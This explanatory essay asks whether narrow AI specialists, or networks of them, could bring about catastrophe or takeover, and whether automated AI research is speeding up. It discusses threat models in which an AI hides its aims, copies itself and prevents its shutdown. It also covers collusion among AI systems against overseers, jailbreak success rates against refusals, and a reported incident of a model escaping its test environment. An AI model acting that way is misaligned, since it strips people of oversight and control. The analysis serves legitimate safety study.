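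*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers confirmed experimentally that it worked. This is somewhat reassuring, though responsible scientists wouldn't attempt the experiment and malicious ones would keep the results secret. According to the review, genome language models still have several limitations, but laboratory automation is narrowing the gap between designing something and making it.

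That gap is the main protection. There is no exact score for a design, so researchers have to test it in a laboratory, which is slower and more expensive than simulating games of chess. A design program also has no laboratory or materials, and no way to handle them. It has no model of people or of the harm a virus could do to them. Someone would have to want the weapon, recognise a promising design, and have the equipment and skill to make it.

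Once someone had released a pathogen, however, it would spread by itself, and the program would have nothing left to do. A hacking specialist would have to keep working while defenders tried to shut it out. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses are harder to contain than ordinary accidents because they replicate, even though they have no plans. So a biological design tool with no goals, persistence or awareness could contribute to a disaster as large as any that a power-seeking system might cause.

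### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to practise, because the score depends on people. Suppose that a developer wants to know which of two approaches persuades more people, and that the true difference is one percentage point. If about half of people agree under either approach, the typical error in the measured difference after $n$ conversations with each is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 20,000 conversations for each approach, the error is half a percentage point, so the difference would only just be clear. Each comparison therefore takes 40,000 conversations. Even 44 million conversations, as many as AlphaZero's games of chess, would allow only 1,100 comparisons, which is very few for a system learning from scratch.

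The operator of a popular app could collect that much data quickly. A developer could also train the system on simulated people, but it might then learn tricks that work only on the simulation. Or the developer could start with a general model that has already learned how people talk, but then the result wouldn't be much of a specialist. CICERO, which plays Diplomacy, is probably the closest anyone has come to building a persuasion specialist, but it earned its high ranking in a game where players expect to be lied to.

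Small effects can still change an election. With 20 million voters and a margin of one percentage point, a campaign could reverse the result by persuading just over 100,000 people, about one voter in 200, to switch sides. But voters also hear from the other side, which could use the same technology, and many decide long before the vote. Carlsmith's example is plausible for a close election, but much less so where one party leads by twenty points.

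An AI specialized in persuasion would need someone to give it an audience and a position to argue for. If it won an election for a human politician, the politician would take office. The AI would gain nothing unless it could keep influencing the politician, which would require knowing what to ask for.

### Autonomous weapons

A weapon is different from the other cases because the danger comes mostly from what people have connected the system to. Swift, the drone that beat human champions at racing, was flown by a specialist trained in a simulator. A similar program on an armed drone would be much more dangerous, even if it flew no better.

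A drone flown by such a specialist would still be far from able to fight a war by itself. It would need people or machines to build it, charge it, arm it and choose its targets. Swift couldn't continue after a crash, and in a war the enemy would try to make the drones crash. An army of drones that shared a fault would be dangerous in another way, because the fault could appear in all of them at once. People would eventually stop such an accident, since the drones would run out of power and ammunition, but a great many people might die first.

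*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a less obvious route to catastrophe, in which AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, which submarines and mobile launchers make possible because they are hard to find. AI might be able to locate them by recognising patterns in sensor data, a task that could suit a specialist with no weapons and no goals.

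A state with such a system might believe that it could attack without suffering retaliation. Its rivals might attack first to avoid losing their ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Their scenario is speculative, and nobody has shown that AI can track submarines this reliably. But if it is right, one specialist could bring about a nuclear war by tracking submarines well, or because a rival wrongly believed that it could track them.

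### How far one skill goes towards takeover

Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI system with the goal of preserving itself might escape human control. It would hide its aims while it was weak, and could run many copies of itself to get more done. It would then influence leaders and public opinion, pay individuals and companies for work, or hack infrastructure. Finally, it would end its dependence on human labour, perhaps with robots, and make sure that nobody could switch it off.

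| Field | What a specialist could contribute | What takeover would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Computers, money, secrets, control of infrastructure | A long-term plan, influence over people, physical work |
| Biological design | A means of mass killing | Laboratory work, protection for whatever the system relies on, a reason to do it |
| Persuasion | Workers, allies, votes | An audience, technical skills, a plan for using the support |
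| Autonomous weapons | Physical force | Production, repairs, targets, political control |

Hacking would bring a specialist closest to takeover, because it can yield money and computing power, which can buy many of the other things a takeover requires. But a hacking specialist would lack the knowledge that it could buy them. It might copy the contents of a bank's servers with no information about what a bank is for. Mass killing is a poor route to takeover for any system that still needs people to run its power stations.

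Carlsmith emphasises that even a very capable power-seeking system would find it hard to gain and keep power. Scientific work can require laboratories and take years, and large projects are difficult to hide. Defenders will also have AI systems, so a skill that would overwhelm today's defences may be ordinary by the time a system has it. A specialist would find these obstacles much harder to overcome because it would not understand what most of them were.

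### Choosing safe domains

Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping persuasion and hacking out of a specialist's domain. They also suggest adding a separate AI system, with no goals of its own, that predicts whether each proposed action could cause harm and blocks the dangerous ones. They admit that these measures can't completely remove the risk.

Leaving out persuasion and hacking makes sense for preventing takeover, but it doesn't cover every catastrophe. A program that designs biological viruses can be bad at both and so pass the test, yet it might be more dangerous than a program that writes advertisements. To prevent misuse, developers would also have to ask what a malicious owner could do with the system's output.

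Some useful domains can't pass the test. Banks and hospitals need programs that find weaknesses in their networks before criminals do, and those programs have to be able to break in. Developers could restrict what such a program can access, but they couldn't remove the dangerous skill without making the program useless. Training could also give a specialist skills that its developers meant to exclude. Bengio and colleagues mention distilling a narrow system from a general one, which means training a smaller system to imitate the general one on a particular task. The smaller system might pick up more of the general one's knowledge than its developers intended, so they would have to test for the excluded skills instead of assuming that these were gone.

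Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the spread of "capable AI hackers and virologists" and want states to keep "weaponizable AI capabilities" away from terrorists and small hostile states. On this view, policy should target dangerous skills, and it matters much less whether the system that has them is general. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect there may be no definite "AGI moment", only risks that grow as skills such as hacking and persuasion improve.

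Whether a system has dangerous skills is a better guide than its generality for preventing misuse, because a narrow virus designer and a general model with the same skill can produce the same virus. It is a weaker guide to the risk of takeover, which depends heavily on how many skills a system can combine. Systems can also have dangerous skills they weren't built to have. The best AI hackers are general models, so a regulator who tested only hacking programs would miss them.

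Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling advanced chips, protecting trained models from theft, and blocking malicious requests. They also point to companies that make DNA to order, which can refuse orders for known pathogens. Chip controls would probably do more to stop people training a specialist than to stop them running a stolen one, so protecting trained models from theft is especially important. Screening DNA orders for known pathogens is also useful, but less so if the design is new.

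### People supply what is missing

In each of these fields, a human user could provide most of what the specialist lacks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem even for Scientist AI, their proposed system that would only explain observations and estimate probabilities. A user could ask it to help design a biological weapon or propaganda tailored to particular voters. A user could also repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, act on the answers, and report the results back. Together, the user and the system would then act as an agent, even though the system would have no goal of its own.

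Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse. In tests of requests designed to get around its safeguards against hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and twenty of them would give OpenAI a good chance of noticing. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But a specialist such as a protein designer may have no way to refuse, because it has never learned what its outputs are for. Its developer can control who has access only until the trained network is public. The Decoder reports that models anyone can download were only about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the AI Security Institute's 32-step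 test.

Specialists are probably most useful to people who already have almost everything else they need. A government laboratory could benefit greatly from a better design program because it has the staff and equipment to use the designs. A lone attacker would get much less from the same program, and might learn more from a general model that could explain the missing steps. So keeping specialists from individual terrorists would leave much of the danger in place, because governments and well-funded groups need the least additional help.

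Accidents are the main exception to the rule that people must supply the goal. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A hacking specialist could do something similar without wanting freedom or knowing that it was in a test. If its training had rewarded it for breaking into every machine it could reach, and the test network were badly isolated, it could break into machines outside the test too.

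## Can many specialists together act as a general agent?

In most of the cases so far, people supplied what a specialist lacked, but other specialists could supply some of it. Carlsmith gives several reasons why developers might build many specialised systems rather than a general one. One is that specialised tools can perform better, as the best dedicated camera does compared with the camera in a phone. But he warns that a well-coordinated set of specialists "can end up acting as a quite general and agentic system".

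Drexler considers a set of specialists a safer way to get general ability. Researchers at Google DeepMind worry that such a set could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing.

### Drexler's services model

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a task that an AI system does for someone within limits on time and resources, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft. When no existing service can do a job, other services help to develop a new one. The collection is comprehensive in the sense that it could eventually do anything a general agent could, but without a single agent at its centre.

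Some services would still be agents. A self-driving car, for instance, plans and acts, but only to finish a trip. For larger decisions, Drexler expects planning services to offer people options. A military commander could ask for several plans with different effects on the enemy, civilians and international opinion, and then choose one. Drexler thinks leaders will keep making these choices themselves because they don't want to give up power.

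Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, on Slate Star Codex, explains the idea by comparing the human body with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

Drexler's main theoretical point is that a system made of rational agents need not behave as one agent. People who assume otherwise often rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called utility. But a group can fail these conditions even if every member meets them. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A utility function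 $u$ for the group would need

$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$$

which is impossible. So the group isn't maximising anything, although each member is.

Drexler also gives practical reasons for thinking services are safer. Developers can test each component separately, limit the information it receives and decide what it remembers. They can have one service criticise another's work, whereas a single agent would have to check its own. He also sees little reason to build a general agent, because customers want particular jobs done.

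That last claim is the least convincing. Alexander points out that a service which only hands plans to a person will be less effective than an agent that carries them out, so there will be pressure to build the agent. He also wonders whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether some tasks need general intelligence because there are very few past cases to learn from, as in planning a defence against nuclear attack. Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge can still provide a bounded service, as a translator does when it uses chemistry to translate a chemistry book. This is a good answer to concerns about the system's goals, but a system with such broad knowledge would no longer be a specialist.

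The voting example shows only that services don't have to form a single agent. Drexler accepts that people could combine them into one, and writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects that someone will build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and services that design AI systems would make building them easier. Criminals and hostile governments could also use services, and companies could use them to make products more addictive. Services that interact could also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler hopes that by the time dangerous agents appear, people will have other highly capable services to help detect and contain them, but that depends on the defenders getting those services first.

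### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on Drexler's picture but focus on what could go wrong. Their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis is that general ability could arise from many limited systems passing tasks to one another. They think this could happen before anyone builds a single general system. If so, developers who tested only individual systems could miss it.

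The process starts when an agent that can't do a task well delegates it to another with better skills or tools. Choosing the right recipient is called routing. If no agent can do the whole task, the agents split it up. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides up the work and assembles the results. Shared protocols let agents built by different companies find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues mention two, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

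In one example, four agents produce a report on a company's finances that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A turns everything into a summary.

This explains the mechanism well, but it's weak evidence that groups will become general before individuals do. The four agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single general model that can search the web and run code can now write such a report. The agents are also closer to general models given specialised jobs than to specialists like AlphaZero, which could not read a filing or ask another agent for help.

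As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, such as Claude Mythos Preview's simulated network attack. Tomašev and colleagues' observation that most models could handle only software tasks that take less than three hours is therefore out of date. This progress weakens the case that general ability will appear in groups first, because a single agent now needs less help. It also makes groups more capable, since each member can do more before handing over its work.

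The economic argument has held up better. A company has no reason to pay for the most capable model if a cheaper, specialised one does the job well enough. How quickly a patchwork forms would therefore depend on how much it costs to connect agents. It could grow slowly as skills accumulate, or appear suddenly when someone releases a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a system that includes people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if AI systems set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs.

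### Recognising a group's abilities

Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, looking for stable clusters that might be turning into "intelligence cores". There may be no clear moment when a network becomes general, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching trends as well as setting thresholds.

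A group can seem to pass this test without combining any skills. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The group is fairly reliable even though no member is, but all the copies do the same thing. A fairer test would give the best member as much computing time as the whole group.

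CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy player, combined a planner that couldn't write messages with a language model that relied on the planner for strategy. Together they could negotiate and win, which neither could do alone. But combining them widened CICERO's range of skills only within Diplomacy, which is far from general ability.

### Adding a planner to a hacker and a persuader

Connecting a hacking specialist, a persuasion specialist and a planner would not be enough for someone to take lasting control of a company.

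| What the set needs | Why it is missing |
|---|---|
| One goal | Training rewarded the hacker for entering machines and the persuader for changing minds, whoever controlled the company |
| A model of the whole situation | Neither specialist can work out what a password or a friendly manager is worth |
| A common format for tasks | The hacker produces files and access, while the persuader needs a person to contact and something to argue for |
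| Memory and feedback | Neither keeps track of the whole plan or notices when another part of it fails |
| Access and money | Something has to start the specialists, pay for computers and keep them running |

Ordinary software could largely provide the common format, memory and access. The goal and the model of the situation are harder to provide, and both belong in the planner. The planner might have to choose between persuading an employee to reveal a password and having the hacker steal it. To choose well, it would have to predict how the employee would react, whether the security team would notice, and what the password would make possible. AlphaZero's planning method could compare these options only if something else supplied the predictions.

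The planner would also have to deal with mistakes. If a plan needs 30 handovers and each works 95% of the time, the chance that all of them work is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

A fixed list of instructions would therefore usually fail. The planner would have to identify what went wrong and find another way, including in situations nobody had prepared it for.

A developer couldn't easily train such a planner by trial and error, for the same reason that nobody can train a chief executive that way. The planner would probably have to be a general model. The combined system would then pursue one goal, but only because someone had added a part that wasn't a specialist.

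### Is the coordinator the general agent?

The planner in this example is a general agent, because it pursues a goal across several fields and can take on new tasks without retraining. It doesn't need to be able to hack, because it can use the specialists as tools. The danger is therefore the familiar one of a general agent.

Keeping the tools separate still has some value because overseers can read the messages between the planner and the hacker, or cut the connection. They can't easily do either when both skills are inside one network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI because more of its activity is visible. That visibility helps only if overseers can keep up with the messages and understand them.

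However, a coordinator doesn't have to be a general agent. A simple router could send legal questions to one service and medical questions to another without any goal beyond each request. A person could also do the coordinating, as Drexler expects. In that case, the specialists might give their owner great power, but they would have no plan to follow without the owner.

Much depends on whether people keep coordinating the specialists. Drexler argues that strategy develops slowly enough for leaders to compare options. That seems plausible for a military campaign but much less so for a cyberattack that unfolds in minutes. There is also competitive pressure to automate long tasks. Carlsmith points out that coordinating specialists is a nuisance, and that most people would rather have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Convenience alone could therefore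 lead people to hand over coordination without anyone deciding that AI systems should be in charge.

### Collusion between specialists

Specialists might also work together without a coordinator. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is rational for two AI systems to cooperate at people's expense if this makes their goals easier to achieve, even if nobody programmed them to. They are particularly concerned about copies and improved versions of one system, because these are likely to share its goals. Among narrow systems, they worry only about agents that try to preserve themselves. A hacking agent and a persuasion agent of that kind could each supply a skill the other lacked.

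Forming an alliance would demand a lot of specialist AIs. A hacking system, for example, would have to represent its own shutdown, identify a persuasion system as able to help prevent it, and have some way to request that help. Two chess engines can't form such an alliance because they have none of these abilities.

Collusion inside a specialist's own field takes much less. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that week, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 5 a week from then on. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the value of next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the price high pays at least as well when

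$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 15 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. If the sellers meet only once, $\delta$ is 0 and undercutting is better.

Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating directly. Such algorithms can be specialists that use only data on prices and profits. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents divided products among themselves or competed less, without being told to. Each agent was doing its assigned job, so testing it alone might not have revealed a problem.

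In both cases, the group achieved something no member could have achieved alone, since one seller can't fix a market's prices. But that outcome depends on other sellers' choices, so it isn't evidence that the group had become more intelligent. The agents in the experiments were general models, so their behavior is only indirect evidence about specialists. The pricing algorithms are better evidence, but they colluded only over prices.

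Drexler thinks designers can easily prevent collusion among systems that answer questions. He would have several different systems propose answers and others criticise them. Each would be a fixed program with no memory of earlier questions and receive only the information it needed for its task. Deception would then require many systems to cooperate without having worked together before, and a single honest critic could expose it. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asked what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligent system.

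Numbers help only if the critics are different. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of going along with a deception. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If they are identical copies that always respond alike, it is still 90%. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that such a failure is hard to spot because many similar agents making the same mistake look like independent confirmation. In this respect, a group of true specialists is safer than copies of one general model, though the copies may be cheaper to develop.

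Drexler's argument is persuasive when one designer controls what every system can see and remember. It is weaker when there are only two systems, one proposing answers and the other checking them, because a single agreement between them is enough for collusion. It also doesn't easily apply to a network where agents from many companies meet repeatedly, remember one another and exchange messages freely.

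### Harm with nobody in charge

A group could also cause harm without a coordinator or secret agreement. AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, using the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

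His main scenario is the "production web". Companies start using AI to manage their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and eventually can operate without human workers. Because they sell cheap goods, it is hard to show in court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

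Critch varies the story to show that its details don't matter much. Engineering could be automated before management, or banks could automate themselves instead of being bypassed. In each version, competition leads to the same outcome because it keeps rewarding faster production. He avoids calling this process an agent because he thinks the term would confuse more than it would help. He argues that making each AI system safe may not be enough, and that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

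The scenario is a useful warning, but competition alone can't produce its ending. A company whose AI systems really served its owners could automate just as fully and compete just as well, and its owners would presumably want breathable air. Critch's story also assumes that the systems' true objectives differ from what people want, which is a fault in the systems themselves. Competition makes that fault more dangerous because a company that pauses to look for it may lose business. The management software in his story, which handles everything from cash flow to personal conflicts, is much closer to a general model than to AlphaZero.

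A mathematical model describes more exactly how organisation can arise with nobody directing it. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) studies agents that meet in pairs and each choose to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Without a way to decide who goes, their best stable strategy is for each to go half the time, which averages only 2.5.

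The agents can do better by using signals about how others have behaved. An agent with a record of going is more likely to go again, and its partners learn to defer. Whether such roles form depends on the loop gain, which is the product of how long agents' identities last, how well agents process the signals, how clearly the signals get through, and how strong the shared conventions are. If the loop gain is above 1, small differences between agents grow until some regularly lead and others follow, while below 1 the differences fade.

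Puelma Touzel did not test this theory on deployed AI systems, and dividing into leaders and followers falls far short of pursuing a common goal. But the model suggests that whoever runs a network of agents could prevent such roles from forming by making the agents' identities less permanent or harder to read. Tomašev and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want every agent to have a permanent identity and a reputation so that people can trace harm to its source. Drexler's analysis of collusion shows the same conflict, because agents cooperate against people more easily when they can recognise one another and observe past behaviour. An operator could show identities to human overseers and hide them from the agents, but the agents would then lose a way to avoid partners that had cheated before.

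## What if the specialist's field is AI research?

A specialist in AI research could build a system with the skills it lacks, so it would not need other specialists to supply them. Even if it had no more information about the world than AlphaZero has, and no goal beyond its current experiment, it could still design a general agent with broad knowledge and lasting goals.

The argument that specialists are safe depends on a system's knowledge, goals and abilities. A specialist in AI research could look safe on all three counts, because the dangerous knowledge and goals would be in the system it built.

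The specialist could also design a general agent without having that as a goal. Suppose developers score it by how well the systems it designs do on 1,000 office tasks, some of which they keep secret until the end. A thousand narrow systems would do badly on the secret tasks, because nobody could have trained a narrow system for them. A general agent would do better, so training would favour designs for general agents even though the scoring rule doesn't include generality. People would still have to choose that score, pay for the training and give the finished agent access to the world.

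In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Many later writers imagined this as a single agent repeatedly rewriting itself.

### Drexler's version

Drexler thinks automating AI research doesn't require a single agent. The research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires every ability, so specialised tools can take them over one by one, and each tool helps people to build the next. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how fast this could go, even if no system ever modifies itself. On this view, automated research could produce self-improving agents but doesn't depend on them.

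He finds this reassuring partly because, in the usual story, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good enough at everything else to take over. Its developers could use the early skill to speed up ordinary research, where they can inspect each step, instead of building it into an agent. Human oversight needn't slow them down much, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the outside world until someone uses it. People can therefore concentrate on overseeing its uses.

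Drexler also expects competition for efficiency to keep the tools narrow, because a component that uses computing power on anything except its task will lose to one that doesn't. He therefore expects well-optimised components to have no spare computing power for pursuing other goals, such as world domination.

The argument about order shows that developers would have a safer option, but not that they would all take it. The argument about efficiency works well for a task such as making a program run faster, but not for the specialist with the 1,000 office tasks, where modeling people and businesses would raise a design's score and so would not be wasted effort.

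Faster AI research is also a problem in itself. Drexler expects that it could bring misuse and economic disruption sooner than people think. He hopes AI services will help contain dangerous agents, which requires research on controlling AI to keep up with research on making it more capable. But capability research is easier to automate, because more of it can be scored.

### Which parts of the research have a score?

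A training recipe needs an automatic score and a great many attempts, and the parts of AI research differ enormously in both.

| Research task | Possible score | Time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of code | Running time, if the output is still correct | Seconds or minutes |
| Finding a better learning rule | Results of the systems trained with it | Hours or days |
| Choosing training data for a leading model | Performance of the finished model | Weeks or months at full size |
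| Choosing a research question | None until people judge the results | Months or years |
| Making a system safe | Safety tests, though it may behave differently elsewhere | Unclear |

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, works on tasks like the one in the top row. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google used a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip, to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the kernel's work, which made it 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in most language models, by up to 32.5%.

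The difference between 23% and 1% is worth working through. If the kernel takes up a fraction $f$ of the training time, then

$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{1.23} = 0.99$$

which makes $f$ about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving on a very expensive training run is still worth a lot of money, and it helped Google to train later models in the same family. But this loop would need a great many such improvements before it resembled an explosion.

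Finding a learning rule is closer to inventing a new AlphaZero. A learning rule determines how a network changes after each experience, and people wrote the one that AlphaZero uses. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes how a machine found one. A second network, the meta-network, takes in what a game-playing agent did and what happened next, and outputs targets for the agent to learn from. Many agents learned to play 57 Atari games this way, while software kept adjusting the meta-network so that agents trained with it would score higher.

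The discovered rule trained better Atari players than the leading human-designed rules, including MuZero's. It also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it.

So one training method has already produced a better one, through a meta-network that contained no knowledge of anything outside video games. This is the nearest real example of a narrow system doing AI research, but it produced a method for training game players. To get a general agent, someone would have to use that method in much broader training, and success in video games is weak evidence that it would help there.

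### Scoring judgement

Nobody has a simple score for whether a research idea is good. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. It estimates that other researchers agree with those answers only 77% of the time, so a system trained to match them would learn some of the original researchers' quirks along with their good judgement.

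When Kirgis and colleagues had agents write whole machine learning papers, the agents' weak point was judgement rather than engineering. According to the newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), nine of the eleven researchers who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors that they couldn't fix, but this never happened. The reviewer David Africa called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The researchers disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or an unwillingness to abandon early ideas.

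In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report a comparable result in political science. They found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model decides which experiment to run next, separately from how well it programs. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which proposes experiments and interprets the results but can't write or run the code. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, does that. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

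Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. To compare a model with it, they take the final score $s$ of whichever did worse and ask how much computing each needed to reach it:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

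If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is 0.05 ahead throughout reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so a 5% better score counts as twice the efficiency. The multiplier is the better guide when a laboratory is short of computing power, but it doesn't show that models can reach results that experts never could.

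The models also invented little. Of 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, none had a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' submissions had no such components either. Most combined known methods, and 8% modified one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for a real invention, so the test can't show whether models are less inventive than people.

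Two other findings make the 2.3 look less impressive. The best humans measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. And when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus was compared with had seen the scores. Still, the drop fits the pattern that AI does best where somebody has already defined success, which researchers at the frontier often have to do for themselves.

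### Is AI research speeding up?

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's coverage that month, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control some of the computing power used to develop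 the next Gemini models.

These accounts may both be true. AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much, for the same reason that a faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training. If programming takes 30% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes

$$0.7 + \frac{0.3}{10} = 0.73$$

of the original time, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. The remaining time goes on waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next.

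AI could also contribute a lot to progress that isn't accelerating. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that people alone would advance at 80% of last year's rate, but AI makes them 25% more productive. Progress would then continue at last year's rate (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), but would slow down without AI. A steady trend therefore can't show how much AI contributes. Both statements also served the interests of those who made them, since a safety report is easier to defend if nothing alarming is happening, and a chief promoting new models has reason to make progress sound dramatic.

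Evidence from outside the company is also mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval. Kinniment and colleagues concluded the same year that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Jaffe and Sherburn show that forecasts of a large speed-up are very sensitive to such measurements. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. The model includes the possibility of a "taste-only singularity", in which AI has taken over the coding and better choices of experiments then make AI progress faster and faster. When Jaffe and Sherburn put in their own growth rate, the probability of this rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.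 It assumes that a trend from eight small tasks, all with quick and reliable scores, also applies to research on thousands of chips.

### Limits of data and hardware

Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a system can't improve itself very far by thinking alone. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts with a model from Nick Bostrom, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further:

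$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $\alpha I$ is its own contribution to the effort, $\beta$ is the contribution of people and $R$ is the difficulty. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ grows in proportion to $I$, the increases in $I$ and $R$ cancel and growth settles to a steady rate, with no explosion. In an intermediate case, where $R$ grows with the square root of $I$, growth keeps accelerating, but less than exponentially. The outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty rises with intelligence, which nobody knows.

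Benthall expected the difficulty of further self-improvement to rise steeply. He treated intelligence as skill at prediction, which a system can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can change its starting assumptions, but not sensibly without new evidence. It can also use better data, but it has to get them from the world. He therefore thought people should worry more about who controls data and storage, although he accepted that his argument was not decisive.

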